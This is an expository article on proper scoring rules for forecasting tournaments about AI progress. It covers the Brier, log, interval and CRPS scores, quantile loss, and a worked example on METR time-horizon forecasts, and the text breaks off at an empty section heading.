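# Scoring rules and penalty design in forecasting tournaments for AI progress

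## What a forecasting tournament on AI progress asks for, and what a scoring rule does

In a forecasting tournament, an organiser publishes questions about the future, entrants answer them by a deadline, and once the outcomes are known, the organiser scores each answer and ranks or pays the entrants by their totals. In tournaments on the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), entrants predict things such as how well the best system will do on some test by December, how much money AI companies will earn, or in which year a machine will first manage a certain kind of work. A scoring rule is the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Entrants usually know the formula in advance, so they can work out which answer will score best, which may not be the one they believe.

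The difficulty is greatest for an entrant who is very unsure. If their honest range for next year's figure is 4 to 64, the scoring rule determines whether they do best by reporting that range or by reporting a narrower one, such as 10 to 30, and getting lucky.

### The questions and the forms of answer

The simplest question has a yes-or-no outcome, and forecasters answer with a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which AI experts gave the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The term means roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave a probability of 80%.

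Forecasters answer other questions with a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage solved, so it has a floor and a ceiling. Revenue has no ceiling and can triple in a year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of one 2025 survey dealt with benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest with real-world effects such as revenue, cyberattacks and public perception. The invitation to the next round, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, again lists benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. Someone must be able to settle each question afterwards. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Forecasting AI Progress* that earlier AI forecasts may have done badly because most aimed at a general notion of machine intelligence, for which no accepted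 measure existed.

A single best guess for a number or a date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A tournament can ask for a few quantiles instead. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability, and the median is the 50% quantile. Assuming that general intelligence arrives before 2100, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave 2039 as their 25% quantile, 2050 as the median and 2065 as the 75% quantile. These dates describe the middle of the belief fairly well, but they don't show how the last quarter of the probability is spread out after 2065.

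An organiser can also ask for a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 90%. An honest 90% interval runs from the forecaster's own 5% quantile to their 95% quantile. Or the organiser can ask for a full distribution, which assigns probability to every possible value. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus describes a system in which entrants spread probability over a range of numbers or dates and state how much lies beyond either end.

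A series of yes/no questions with rising thresholds gives nearly the same information as a median and a 90% interval. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, people bet play money on the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI system would be able to complete by the end of the year. Early in 2026, they put 95% on more than 8 hours, 53% on more than 20, 45% on more than 21 and 5% on more than 50. These probabilities imply a median a little above 20 hours and a 90% interval of 8 to 50 hours.

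### Why the obvious rule fails

A score can be a reward or a penalty, and the two differ only by a minus sign. Metaculus publishes rewards, while the statistician Gneiting uses penalties in a set of lecture slides. Every score below is a penalty, so lower is better.

Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can only work with the expected penalty, which is the average of the possible penalties, each weighted by the probability the forecaster actually believes that outcome has. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and states a probability q. The expected penalty is 0.7 times the penalty for stating q if the event happens, plus 0.3 times the penalty for stating q if it does not.

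A penalty of 1 minus the probability given to what happened rewards forecasters for exaggerating. The rule is a natural first idea because forecasts nearer the truth get smaller penalties. Someone who said 70% gets a penalty of 0.30 on a yes and 0.70 on a no. But if a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is 70% and states q, the expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. Stating the honest 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Each extra point of stated confidence lowers the penalty on a yes by as much as it raises the penalty on a no, and yes is more likely, so the forecaster does best by stating 100%. Metaculus uses a die to show the same problem in the other direction. The chance of a six is about 17%, yet under this linear rule a forecaster who says 5% does better on average than one who says 17%.

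The Brier score fixes this by squaring the difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Stating 70% gives a penalty of 0.09 on a yes and 0.49 on a no. Raising q still lowers the penalty on a yes, but by less and less as q nears 100%, while each increase adds more to the penalty on a no. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the two effects balance on average at q = 70%. The expected penalty is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The forecaster can't reduce the 0.21, which comes from the event being uncertain, and the second term is zero only when q equals the belief.

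The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For numbers and dates, it uses a probability density instead. Its expected value is also lowest at 70%, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. With natural logarithms, as Metaculus points out, going from 99% to 99.9% lowers the penalty by only 0.009 if the event happens and raises it by another 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty.

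| Stated probability | Expected linear penalty | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (the belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Let G be the distribution that the forecaster believes, F the one that the forecaster states, X the outcome and S the penalty. The rule is proper if, for every F and G, the average of S(G, X) over outcomes drawn from G is no larger than the average of S(F, X) over the same outcomes. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It checks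 only whether the outcome that the forecaster called most likely came true. Our forecaster, who believes 70%, expects a penalty of 0.3 under this rule whether they say 51%, 70% or 99%.

Even a strictly proper rule may give forecasters only a weak incentive to report what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 70% and reports 80% has an expected penalty of 0.22 instead of 0.21, a difference much smaller than the effect of luck on any one question. Honest reporting is also guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a forecaster who wants a low penalty on average, which is not quite the aim of someone who wants to come first.

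The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed the squared score to prevent this. Gneiting and Raftery trace both the log score and the general idea of properness to Good in 1952.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

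A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. For interval forecasts, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. About 90% of a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should contain it.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. Brier published ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell which occasions would be wet. On Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for rain and no rain and runs from 0 (best) to 2, that constant forecast scores 0.42. The real forecasts scored 0.19 because they moved well away from 30%, mostly in the right direction.

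The constant forecast lacks sharpness, meaning how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) aim to make forecasts as sharp as possible "subject to calibration", and they use a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, a computer drew a current state of the weather and then an outcome scattered around that state. One imaginary forecaster saw the state and gave the correct distribution, while another knew only the long-run climate and gave the same broad distribution every time. Both passed the standard calibration check, though the second forecaster's 90% intervals were about 40% wider.

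Coverage is also easy to fake. An entrant with ten questions can get exactly 90% coverage by giving a range from zero to a trillion on nine of them and a range that is sure to miss on the tenth. If a tournament rewarded only narrow ranges, entrants would shrink theirs to a point. A usable rule has to penalize both wide ranges and misses, as the interval score does by adding the range's width to a penalty for missing.

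A short tournament also reveals little about anyone's calibration. Over ten independent questions, a forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated will miss two or more about a quarter of the time. Questions on AI are rarely independent, because one surprisingly capable model can push scores on many benchmarks above the upper ends of everyone's intervals at once.

### Why width matters for AI

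Even current AI ability is hard to estimate. The measure that attracts most attention is the time horizon published by METR, a small research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described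 abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. A tournament compares each forecast with the published estimate, not the true value, so forecasters also have to allow for this uncertainty.

The pace of progress is also uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because growth compounds, the two ends of that interval lead to very different outcomes. A quantity that used to double twice a year would grow eightfold in a year if its growth sped up by a factor of 1.5, and nearly fiftyfold if it sped up by 2.8.

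*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author made predictions for the year on January 14 and within about a month found the ones on software engineering much too conservative.

The ends of the range, which the median doesn't show, also matter to the people who use these forecasts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want forecasts so that governments can plan and safety researchers can set priorities, and the experts they consulted ranked getting forecasts to guide action among the field's most important problems. Someone preparing safeguards needs the upper end of the range to see how capable systems might plausibly become, while a firm about to spend heavily on automation has more reason to look at the lower end.

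### A worked example: the longest time horizon at the end of a year

Suppose a tournament asks for the longest 50% time horizon that METR has measured for any AI system by the end of a given year. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the system can run unattended.

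One entrant's best guess is 16 hours. The entrant thinks in doublings: 32 hours is one doubling up, 8 hours is one doubling down, and the two seem equally likely to be passed. On that scale the belief has the bell shape of a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.22 doublings. A normal distribution leaves 5% of its probability beyond 1.645 standard deviations on each side, which here comes to two doublings. The honest 90% interval is therefore 4 to 64 hours. These numbers are illustrative and not a current forecast. (In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a real question of this kind might prove hard to settle.)

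The same belief is lopsided when measured in hours. The lower end is 12 hours below the median of 16, the upper end is 48 hours above it, and the mean is about 23 hours. Some scoring formulas use hours and others use doublings, and an honest range can score very differently under the two.

The bell shape is a convenient simplification, and equal numbers of doublings are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who accepted this finding might well have a skewed belief even on the scale of doublings.

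Suppose the scoring rule leads this entrant to halve the range on that scale and state 8 to 32 hours as a 90% interval. The entrant believes that range has only a 59% chance of containing the outcome. A reader who takes the interval at face value will put the chance of a horizon beyond 32 hours at 5%, when the entrant thinks it is about 21%.

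## Scoring an interval by its width and its misses

Every scoring rule for intervals weighs width against misses, and the simplest rules weigh them badly. An entrant who believes the range is 4 to 64 hours gains by stating 8 to 32 only if the rule penalizes width too heavily relative to misses.

### Counting hits

If a miss loses one point and a hit loses none, width isn't penalized, and the best answer to any question is a range from zero to infinity. Rewarding coverage close to 90% is no better, because an entrant can fake it by giving huge ranges on 90% of the questions and ranges that are sure to miss on the rest.

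Checking coverage separately on easy and hard questions wouldn't expose such an entrant either. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a procedure that ignores the question and gives the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty range otherwise. Each answer has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, whatever the question, but none carries any information. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), statistical methods that must guarantee 90% coverage in every individual case, without assuming anything about the data, can't do much better. Their ranges have infinite length on average when the cases vary continuously.

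If an organiser prefers the narrowest average range among entrants with the right coverage, entrants can gain by giving ranges that are too narrow on the hardest questions. Gneiting and Raftery showed this in a simulation of a long series in which the next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. Three methods each produced 100,000 intervals at the 95% level, and all three had coverage very close to 95%. One method used the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at every step, and its intervals had an average width of 4.00. Another had an average width of 3.79, but its interval shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. Capturing the outcome takes the widest interval when uncertainty is greatest, so a forecaster who is allowed a few misses saves the most width by missing then. An entrant in an AI tournament could do the same by giving careful ranges for benchmarks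 near their ceiling and a single number for next year's revenue.

### A fixed fee for a miss

Another natural rule sets the penalty to the width of the range plus a fixed amount for a miss. Suppose the entrant from the running example, with a median of 16 hours and a standard deviation of 1.22 doublings, faces a penalty of the width in doublings plus 5 for a miss. Widening the range slightly lowers the expected penalty only if the entrant's probability density over the added stretch is above 1/5 per doubling. More generally, as Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008) explain in *Trading Bias for Precision*, the best range contains exactly the values whose density is above one divided by the fixed amount. For this entrant, the best range is about 7 to 37 hours, which has a 68% chance of containing the outcome.

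A second entrant might have the same median but be twice as unsure. This entrant's density never rises above 0.16 per doubling, so widening the interval always adds more to the width penalty than it takes off the expected penalty for misses. The best report is therefore the single value of 16 hours, which is narrower than the first entrant's interval even though the second entrant is less certain.

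Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) described this problem in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*. The problem arises because width can grow without limit but the fee can't. A higher fee helps only a forecaster whose uncertainty matches it. The first entrant would state an honest 90% interval if the fee were about 11.8, and the second if it were about 23.6. The organiser would therefore have to know how unsure each entrant was before setting the fee.

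Casella and colleagues proposed replacing the width with a quantity that levels off as the range grows, which prevents the collapse to a point. But Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that the coverage of the best report still depends on a constant, and that the right constant depends on the unknown distribution of the outcome. Rice and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a fixed penalty treats a near miss and a wild one alike, although being close is useful for most measured quantities.

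### The interval score

The interval score makes the cost of a miss grow with the distance. If the stated range runs from l to u, the outcome is x and the stated probability is 1 − α, the penalty is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − x, 0) + (2/α) × max(x − u, 0).

The first term is the width. The other two are both zero when the outcome lies inside the range, and only one of them is positive when it lies outside. The formula is often named after Winkler, who published on it in 1972, though Gneiting and Raftery also trace it to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) describe it as the most common score for intervals of this kind, with versions used in large competitions on energy, business and COVID-19 forecasting.

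To see which range is best, let X be the unknown outcome and f the density that the entrant believes. The expected penalty is

E(l, u) = (u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − x) f(x) dx + (2/α) ∫ (x − u) f(x) dx,

where the first integral runs over outcomes below l and the second over outcomes above u. Raising u by a tiny amount widens the range by that amount and shortens every miss above it by the same amount. The derivatives are therefore

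∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(X > u) and ∂E/∂l = −1 + (2/α) P(X < l).

Both first derivatives of the expected score are zero when P(X > u) = α/2 and P(X < l) = α/2. This is a minimum because the second derivatives, (2/α) f(u) and (2/α) f(l), are positive wherever the density is positive, and each first derivative depends on only one end of the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and the best ends are the entrant's own 5% and 95% quantiles.

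Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by a hundredth of a doubling adds 0.01 to the width penalty and reduces the miss penalty by 0.20 if the outcome lies beyond it. The extra width is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is above one in twenty. This threshold is the same however confident the entrant is, and whether their beliefs are symmetric or lopsided, so the organiser can set the multiplier without knowing anything about the entrants.

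In the Gneiting and Raftery simulation, the method that used the true quantiles had the lowest average penalty, 9.55. The method whose interval shrank to a point when prediction was hardest averaged 10.64, despite having narrower intervals. The third method gave the same wide interval at every step and averaged 16.09.

The multiplier 2/α rises quickly with the stated probability. The table lists it alongside the honest ranges of the entrant in the running example, whose penalties are measured in doublings.

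| Stated probability | Multiplier on a miss | Honest range | Width in doublings | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 9 to 28 hours | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 10 | 5.4 to 47 hours | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 to 64 hours | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 200 | 1.8 to 140 hours | 6.3 | 7.0 |

At the 99% level, missing by one doubling adds 200 to the penalty, about thirty times the width of the honest range. One such miss could decide a tournament of twenty questions. An organiser who wants to learn about extreme outcomes from 99% intervals therefore needs many questions for the total scores to be informative.

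The organiser also has to set the interval's probability level. Entrants who could choose would pick a low one, because an honest 50% interval has a smaller expected penalty than an honest 90% one. The interval score gives no bonus for claiming more confidence in the same range. If an entrant calls the range 8 to 10 a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, the penalty for a hit stays the same and the added penalty for a miss doubles. The score tests the endpoints an entrant chooses for the level the organiser set, not the level itself.

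### The running example in doublings

One hour is zero on the scale of doublings, so the median of 16 hours is at 4 and the honest range of 4 to 64 hours runs from 2 to 6. If the outcome is inside that range, the penalty is its width, 4. If the outcome is 128 hours, one doubling above the upper end, the penalty is 4 + 20 = 24. A forecaster who instead states 8 to 32 hours has a penalty of 2 if the outcome is inside that range, but 22 if the outcome is 64 hours.

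For a range that extends w doublings on either side of the median, and a normal belief with standard deviation σ, the expected penalty at the 90% level is

2w + 40σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = w/σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. For the honest range, w is 2 and z is 1.645, so the bracket is about 0.021 and the expected penalty for misses is about 1.0. Adding the width of 4 gives a total of 5.0.

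| Stated range | Width in doublings | Chance of a hit | Expected cost of misses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours exactly | 0 | 0% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 8 to 32 hours | 2 | 59% | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 5.7 to 45 hours | 3 | 78% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 to 64 hours (the belief) | 4 | 90% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 to 128 hours | 6 | 98.6% | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 to 256 hours | 8 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 8.0 |

Halving the range's width, measured in doublings, raises the expected penalty by 2.6, and doubling it raises the penalty by 3.0. A range 1.5 times too wide adds 1.1, and one 1.5 times too narrow adds 1.0. Because the interval score penalizes the two errors about equally, entrants have no reason to add width as a precaution. An entrant who is unsure should account for that doubt when estimating the quantiles, then report them unchanged. Shifting the range also raises the penalty. Stating 8 to 128 hours, which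 is as wide as the honest range but one doubling higher, gives an expected penalty of 6.9.

As with the Brier score, the incentive is weak close to the honest answer. Cutting a quarter off the width adds only half a point to the average penalty. Luck on a single question can easily hide even a large distortion. The overconfident range of 8 to 32 hours gets a lower penalty than the honest one, by up to two points, whenever the outcome lies within 1.1 doublings of the median, and the entrant believes there is a 63% chance of that. Otherwise its penalty is higher by as much as 18 points.

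### Scoring each quantile separately

The interval score is the sum of two simpler scores, one for each end of the interval. Each is based on quantile loss, which scores a single stated quantile r at level τ. The penalty is τ × (x − r) if the outcome x is above r, and (1 − τ) × (r − x) if it is below. At τ = 50%, the two sides have equal weight, and the loss is half the absolute error, which is lowest on average at the median. At τ = 95%, a stated value that is too low is penalized 19 times as much per unit as one that is too high. A firm renting computing capacity faces the same trade-off if each idle machine costs it $1 and each missing machine costs it $19, so it should rent enough for the 95% quantile of its needs.

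The interval score is proportional to the sum of two quantile losses, that of l at level α/2 and that of u at level 1 − α/2. When the outcome x lies inside the range, the sum is (α/2)(x − l) + (α/2)(u − x), or α/2 times the width. When x lies above u, the sum is α/2 times the width plus the distance x − u. Multiplying either sum by 2/α gives the interval score, and the same holds when x lies below l. For the honest range and an outcome of 128 hours, which is 7 on the scale of doublings, the loss is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for the lower end and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the upper end. Twenty times their sum is 24, as before.

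Scoring rules designed for probabilities don't work for quantiles, as Jose and Winkler (2009) point out in *Evaluating quantile assessments*. Suppose an organiser asks for a 5% quantile and applies the Brier score to the event that the outcome falls below it, with 5% as the stated probability. An honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.0475, but an entrant who states a value so low that the outcome can't fall below it gets a penalty of only 0.0025 every time. The Brier score works when the organiser fixes the event, but here the entrant chooses it by stating the quantile.

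Jose and Winkler study a family of linear scores for quantiles that includes quantile loss. These scores make honest quantiles optimal, work for any number of quantiles on one question, and give better expected results to forecasters whose distributions are less spread out. A tournament can therefore ask for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles and add up the losses. Since each loss depends on only one quantile, adding the median doesn't change the best choice for the ends of the interval. The organiser can also give the upper quantiles more weight without giving forecasters a reason to change their answers, as long as every weight is positive.

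Quantile losses also give sensible results when an organiser combines several people's forecasts. A 2017 paper, *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs*, proposes that a group's combined quantile should score better than a randomly chosen member's only if the members' quantiles lie on both sides of the outcome. Suppose two entrants put their 95% quantiles at 32 and 128 hours. Their average, taken in doublings, is 64 hours. If the outcome is 64 hours, the average has a loss of zero, while the entrants have losses of 0.95 and 0.05. If the outcome is 8 hours, both quantiles are above it, and the average has a loss of 0.15, which is the mean of the entrants' losses.

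### Objections from practice

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, reports that users of a training app who received points under proper rules for intervals expected a hit to earn points and a miss to lose them. No setting of the interval score can guarantee this. For example, if the outcome is 33 hours, an entrant who said 8 to 32 misses and gets a penalty of 2.9, while an entrant who said 4 to 64 hits and gets a penalty of 4. Users also found it strange that an outcome at the edge of a range counts as much as one in the middle.

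Some people have responded to that second complaint by adding a penalty for the distance between the outcome and the midpoint of the range, as in Schmalensee's 1976 score, which Askanazi and colleagues discuss. This penalty is harmless when the entrant's belief is symmetric, but it distorts the reported range when the belief is lopsided. The midpoint of a range of 4 to 64 hours is 34, while the entrant's median is 16, so the penalty would give the entrant a reason to lower both ends. Asking for the median as well, and adding its quantile loss, rewards a good central estimate without this distortion.

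Greenberg's more serious objections are that the penalty for one bad forecast can be unlimited, and that people who admit to knowing almost nothing get a very large penalty for their wide range. Those people do score badly, but they would expect to score worse with any narrower range, so they still have a reason to be honest if they must answer. If entrants can skip the question without a penalty, they all will, because every range of positive width carries one. Totals are comparable only between entrants who answered the same questions.

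Limiting the penalty for misses without changing the penalty for width would make the rule improper. Greenberg observes that in the family of proper interval scores that Gneiting and Raftery describe, the way the penalty grows with width also determines how it grows with the distance of a miss. Gneiting and Raftery didn't know whether any proper interval scores fell outside this family, but Brehmer and Gneiting report that, under suitable regularity conditions, essentially all of them belong to it. Scores in the family can measure widths and misses on different scales. Greenberg, citing a 2018 discussion by Garrabrant, also gives a version that uses logarithms, which requires outcomes that are always above zero. The running example uses this version.

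The interval score is proper, even though it differs from the log score. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. That result doesn't apply to the interval score, which uses the distance from the interval to the outcome and asks for only two quantiles rather than a whole distribution.

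An organiser could instead fit a bell curve to each stated range and apply the log score to that curve. But entrants would then do best by stating the range whose curve matches the mean and standard deviation of their belief. The ends of that range are the wrong quantiles if the belief isn't bell-shaped. Measured in hours, the belief of the entrant in the running example has a mean and standard deviation of about 23, so their best "90% interval" would run from −15 to 61 hours.

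### Which intervals a rule can elicit

The phrase "90% interval" is ambiguous. An equal-tailed interval leaves 5% of the probability on each side, and the interval score rewards forecasters for reporting this one honestly. The shortest interval is the narrowest range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The two are the same for a symmetric belief with a single peak, but they can differ widely for a skewed one. In the running example, the equal-tailed interval is 4 to 64 hours and the shortest is about 1.3 to 47 hours. The shortest interval leaves almost 10% of the probability above it and less than 0.2% below, so a reader who assumed a 5% chance of exceeding 47 hours would underestimate that chance by about half.

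Brehmer and Gneiting ask which types of interval a scoring rule can elicit, meaning that an entrant's true interval of that type has a lower expected penalty than any other report. A rule can elicit equal-tailed intervals because they consist of two quantiles. It can't elicit "any range with 90% coverage" or, at least for broad classes of beliefs, the shortest such range.

One of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples shows why a scoring rule can't always reward the shortest interval. Belief A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 2 and 5, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Belief B spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest interval is 0 to 2. Now suppose an entrant is almost sure of A but gives B a small weight, such as one in a thousand. However small that weight is, the range from 0 to 1 now contains slightly less than 90% of the probability,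 and the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2. The expected penalty for each interval is an average, so it changes gradually with the weights. If a rule makes 0 to 1 strictly better than 0 to 2 under A, it still does so when B has a small enough weight, even though the shortest interval is then 0 to 2. No rule can therefore reward the shortest interval under all these beliefs. The proof for broader classes also relies on beliefs with gaps, where some values have no probability. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable rule exists for beliefs without gaps, such as mixtures of bell curves.

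A modal interval is the range of a fixed length that is most likely to contain the outcome. Essentially the only rule that elicits it is a simple count of hits, which works only when the organiser, rather than the entrant, chooses the width. But the answer then no longer shows how unsure the entrant is. If asked for the best range two doublings wide, the entrant in the running example would say 8 to 32 hours, and so would someone twice as unsure.

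Many scoring rules work for equal-tailed intervals, but Brehmer and Gneiting prove that only the interval score has two further properties, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the forecast. The first is symmetry, meaning that the penalty stays the same when the outcome and both ends of the interval change sign. The second can take either of two forms. Either adding the same amount to the outcome and both ends leaves the penalty unchanged, or multiplying them all by a positive number multiplies the penalty by that number and the penalty varies smoothly with the ends. These are reasonable demands for temperatures or dates. The interval score meets them on any scale the organiser chooses, so they don't settle whether to measure AI progress in hours or in doublings.

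Skewed beliefs need no special treatment as long as entrants know to report equal-tailed intervals. With the interval score in hours, the entrant in the running example expects a penalty of about 94 for reporting 4 to 64, but about 102 for reporting the shortest interval. Askanazi and colleagues give a case where the score ranks a badly calibrated forecaster above a well calibrated one. For a belief concentrated near zero, the shortest 75% interval is 0.13 wide and has an expected penalty of 0.29. An interval that is 0.19 wide and has only 70% coverage has a lower expected penalty, 0.26, because its ends are closer to those of the equal-tailed interval.

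Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to replace intervals with full distributions. Their argument is strong when a researcher has to compare intervals without knowing which quantiles the forecasters meant. A tournament organiser can avoid this problem by asking explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "a 90% interval".

A smaller difficulty arises when outcomes are whole numbers, as they would be in a question about how many of three hard problems an AI system will solve. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a forecaster gives probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3. For an 80% interval, the ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected penalty of 3, although their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. The forecaster has no reason under this score to prefer one of them, so an organiser can't infer much from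 the width of intervals on such questions. Asking for the probability of each count avoids the tie.

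## Scoring a full distribution

Two entrants can both state a 90% interval of 4 to 64 hours even though one gives a horizon above 500 hours a 1 in 25 chance and the other gives it 1 in 10,000. The interval score gives both the same score, so an organiser who cares about the difference has to ask for a whole distribution. The two main rules for scoring a distribution are the log score, which depends only on the density the forecaster placed on the outcome, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which also depends on how far the rest of the forecast lies from the outcome.

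### The log score

Any exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero, so the log score uses the stated density f instead:

S(f, x) = −ln f(x).

A density is a probability per unit, here per doubling. In the running example, the honest bell curve has a density of 0.33 per doubling at 16 hours and 0.085 at 64 hours. The penalty is therefore 1.1 if the outcome is 16 hours and 2.5 if it is 64 hours. A very sharp forecast can have a density above 1, which makes the penalty negative. This is harmless because only differences between penalties matter.

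The logarithm is essential. As Gneiting and Raftery show, rewarding the density itself would encourage exaggeration, just as the linear rule does for yes/no questions. To see why the log score is proper, let g be the density that the forecaster believes. Stating f instead of g raises the expected penalty by

∫ g(x) ln[g(x)/f(x)] dx.

For any positive number t, −ln t is at least 1 − t, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Setting t = f/g shows that the extra penalty is at least ∫ g(x) dx − ∫ f(x) dx. Both densities integrate to 1, so this lower bound is zero, and the extra penalty is zero only when f and g are the same. Statisticians call the extra penalty the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

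### CRPS

Let F(y) be the stated probability that the outcome is at most y. Then

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. Each value of y defines a yes/no question, "Will the outcome be at most y?", and the squared term is the Brier score on that question. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. The rule goes back to Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*.

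CRPS is proper because the Brier score is. At each threshold, stating F(y) instead of the believed probability G(y) raises the expected penalty by (F(y) − G(y))². The total extra penalty is therefore ∫ (F(y) − G(y))² dy, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Strict properness also requires the distributions to have finite means.

Gneiting and Raftery give a second form of the score. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution, and E denotes an average over such draws, then

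CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. Used alone, it would reward forecasters for stating a single point at their median. The second term offsets the penalty for spread by enough that forecasters do best by reporting the distribution they believe. For a single-point forecast the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error, so an organiser can compare single best guesses with full distributions. CRPS also equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, so adding up the losses on five or nine quantiles gives a rough version of it.

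### What each rule needs from the forecaster

The log score needs a density wherever the outcome might fall, while CRPS needs only the cumulative probabilities. This matters when an entrant puts probability on a single exact value, such as a 20% chance that a system will score exactly 100% on a benchmark, because no ordinary density can express that. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about rainfall, which is often exactly zero.

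Outcomes that can take only certain values cause the opposite problem. Scores on a 50-problem benchmark are always multiples of 2%, so an entrant could put a thin spike on each multiple and make the density there as high as they liked. Gneiting and Raftery report that the log score encouraged this in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Scoring the probability assigned to each possible value removes the problem, and Metaculus does this on its discrete questions.

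If entrants state only a few quantiles, the organiser has to assume a density between them to use the log score. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this. They took studies in which experts had given five quantiles, removed the 25% and 75% quantiles, and tried to recover them from the other three. Neither a piecewise flat density nor a flexible smooth curve predicted the missing quantiles well. A log score computed this way therefore depends partly on the organiser's guess about the density's shape.

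### What the wrong width costs

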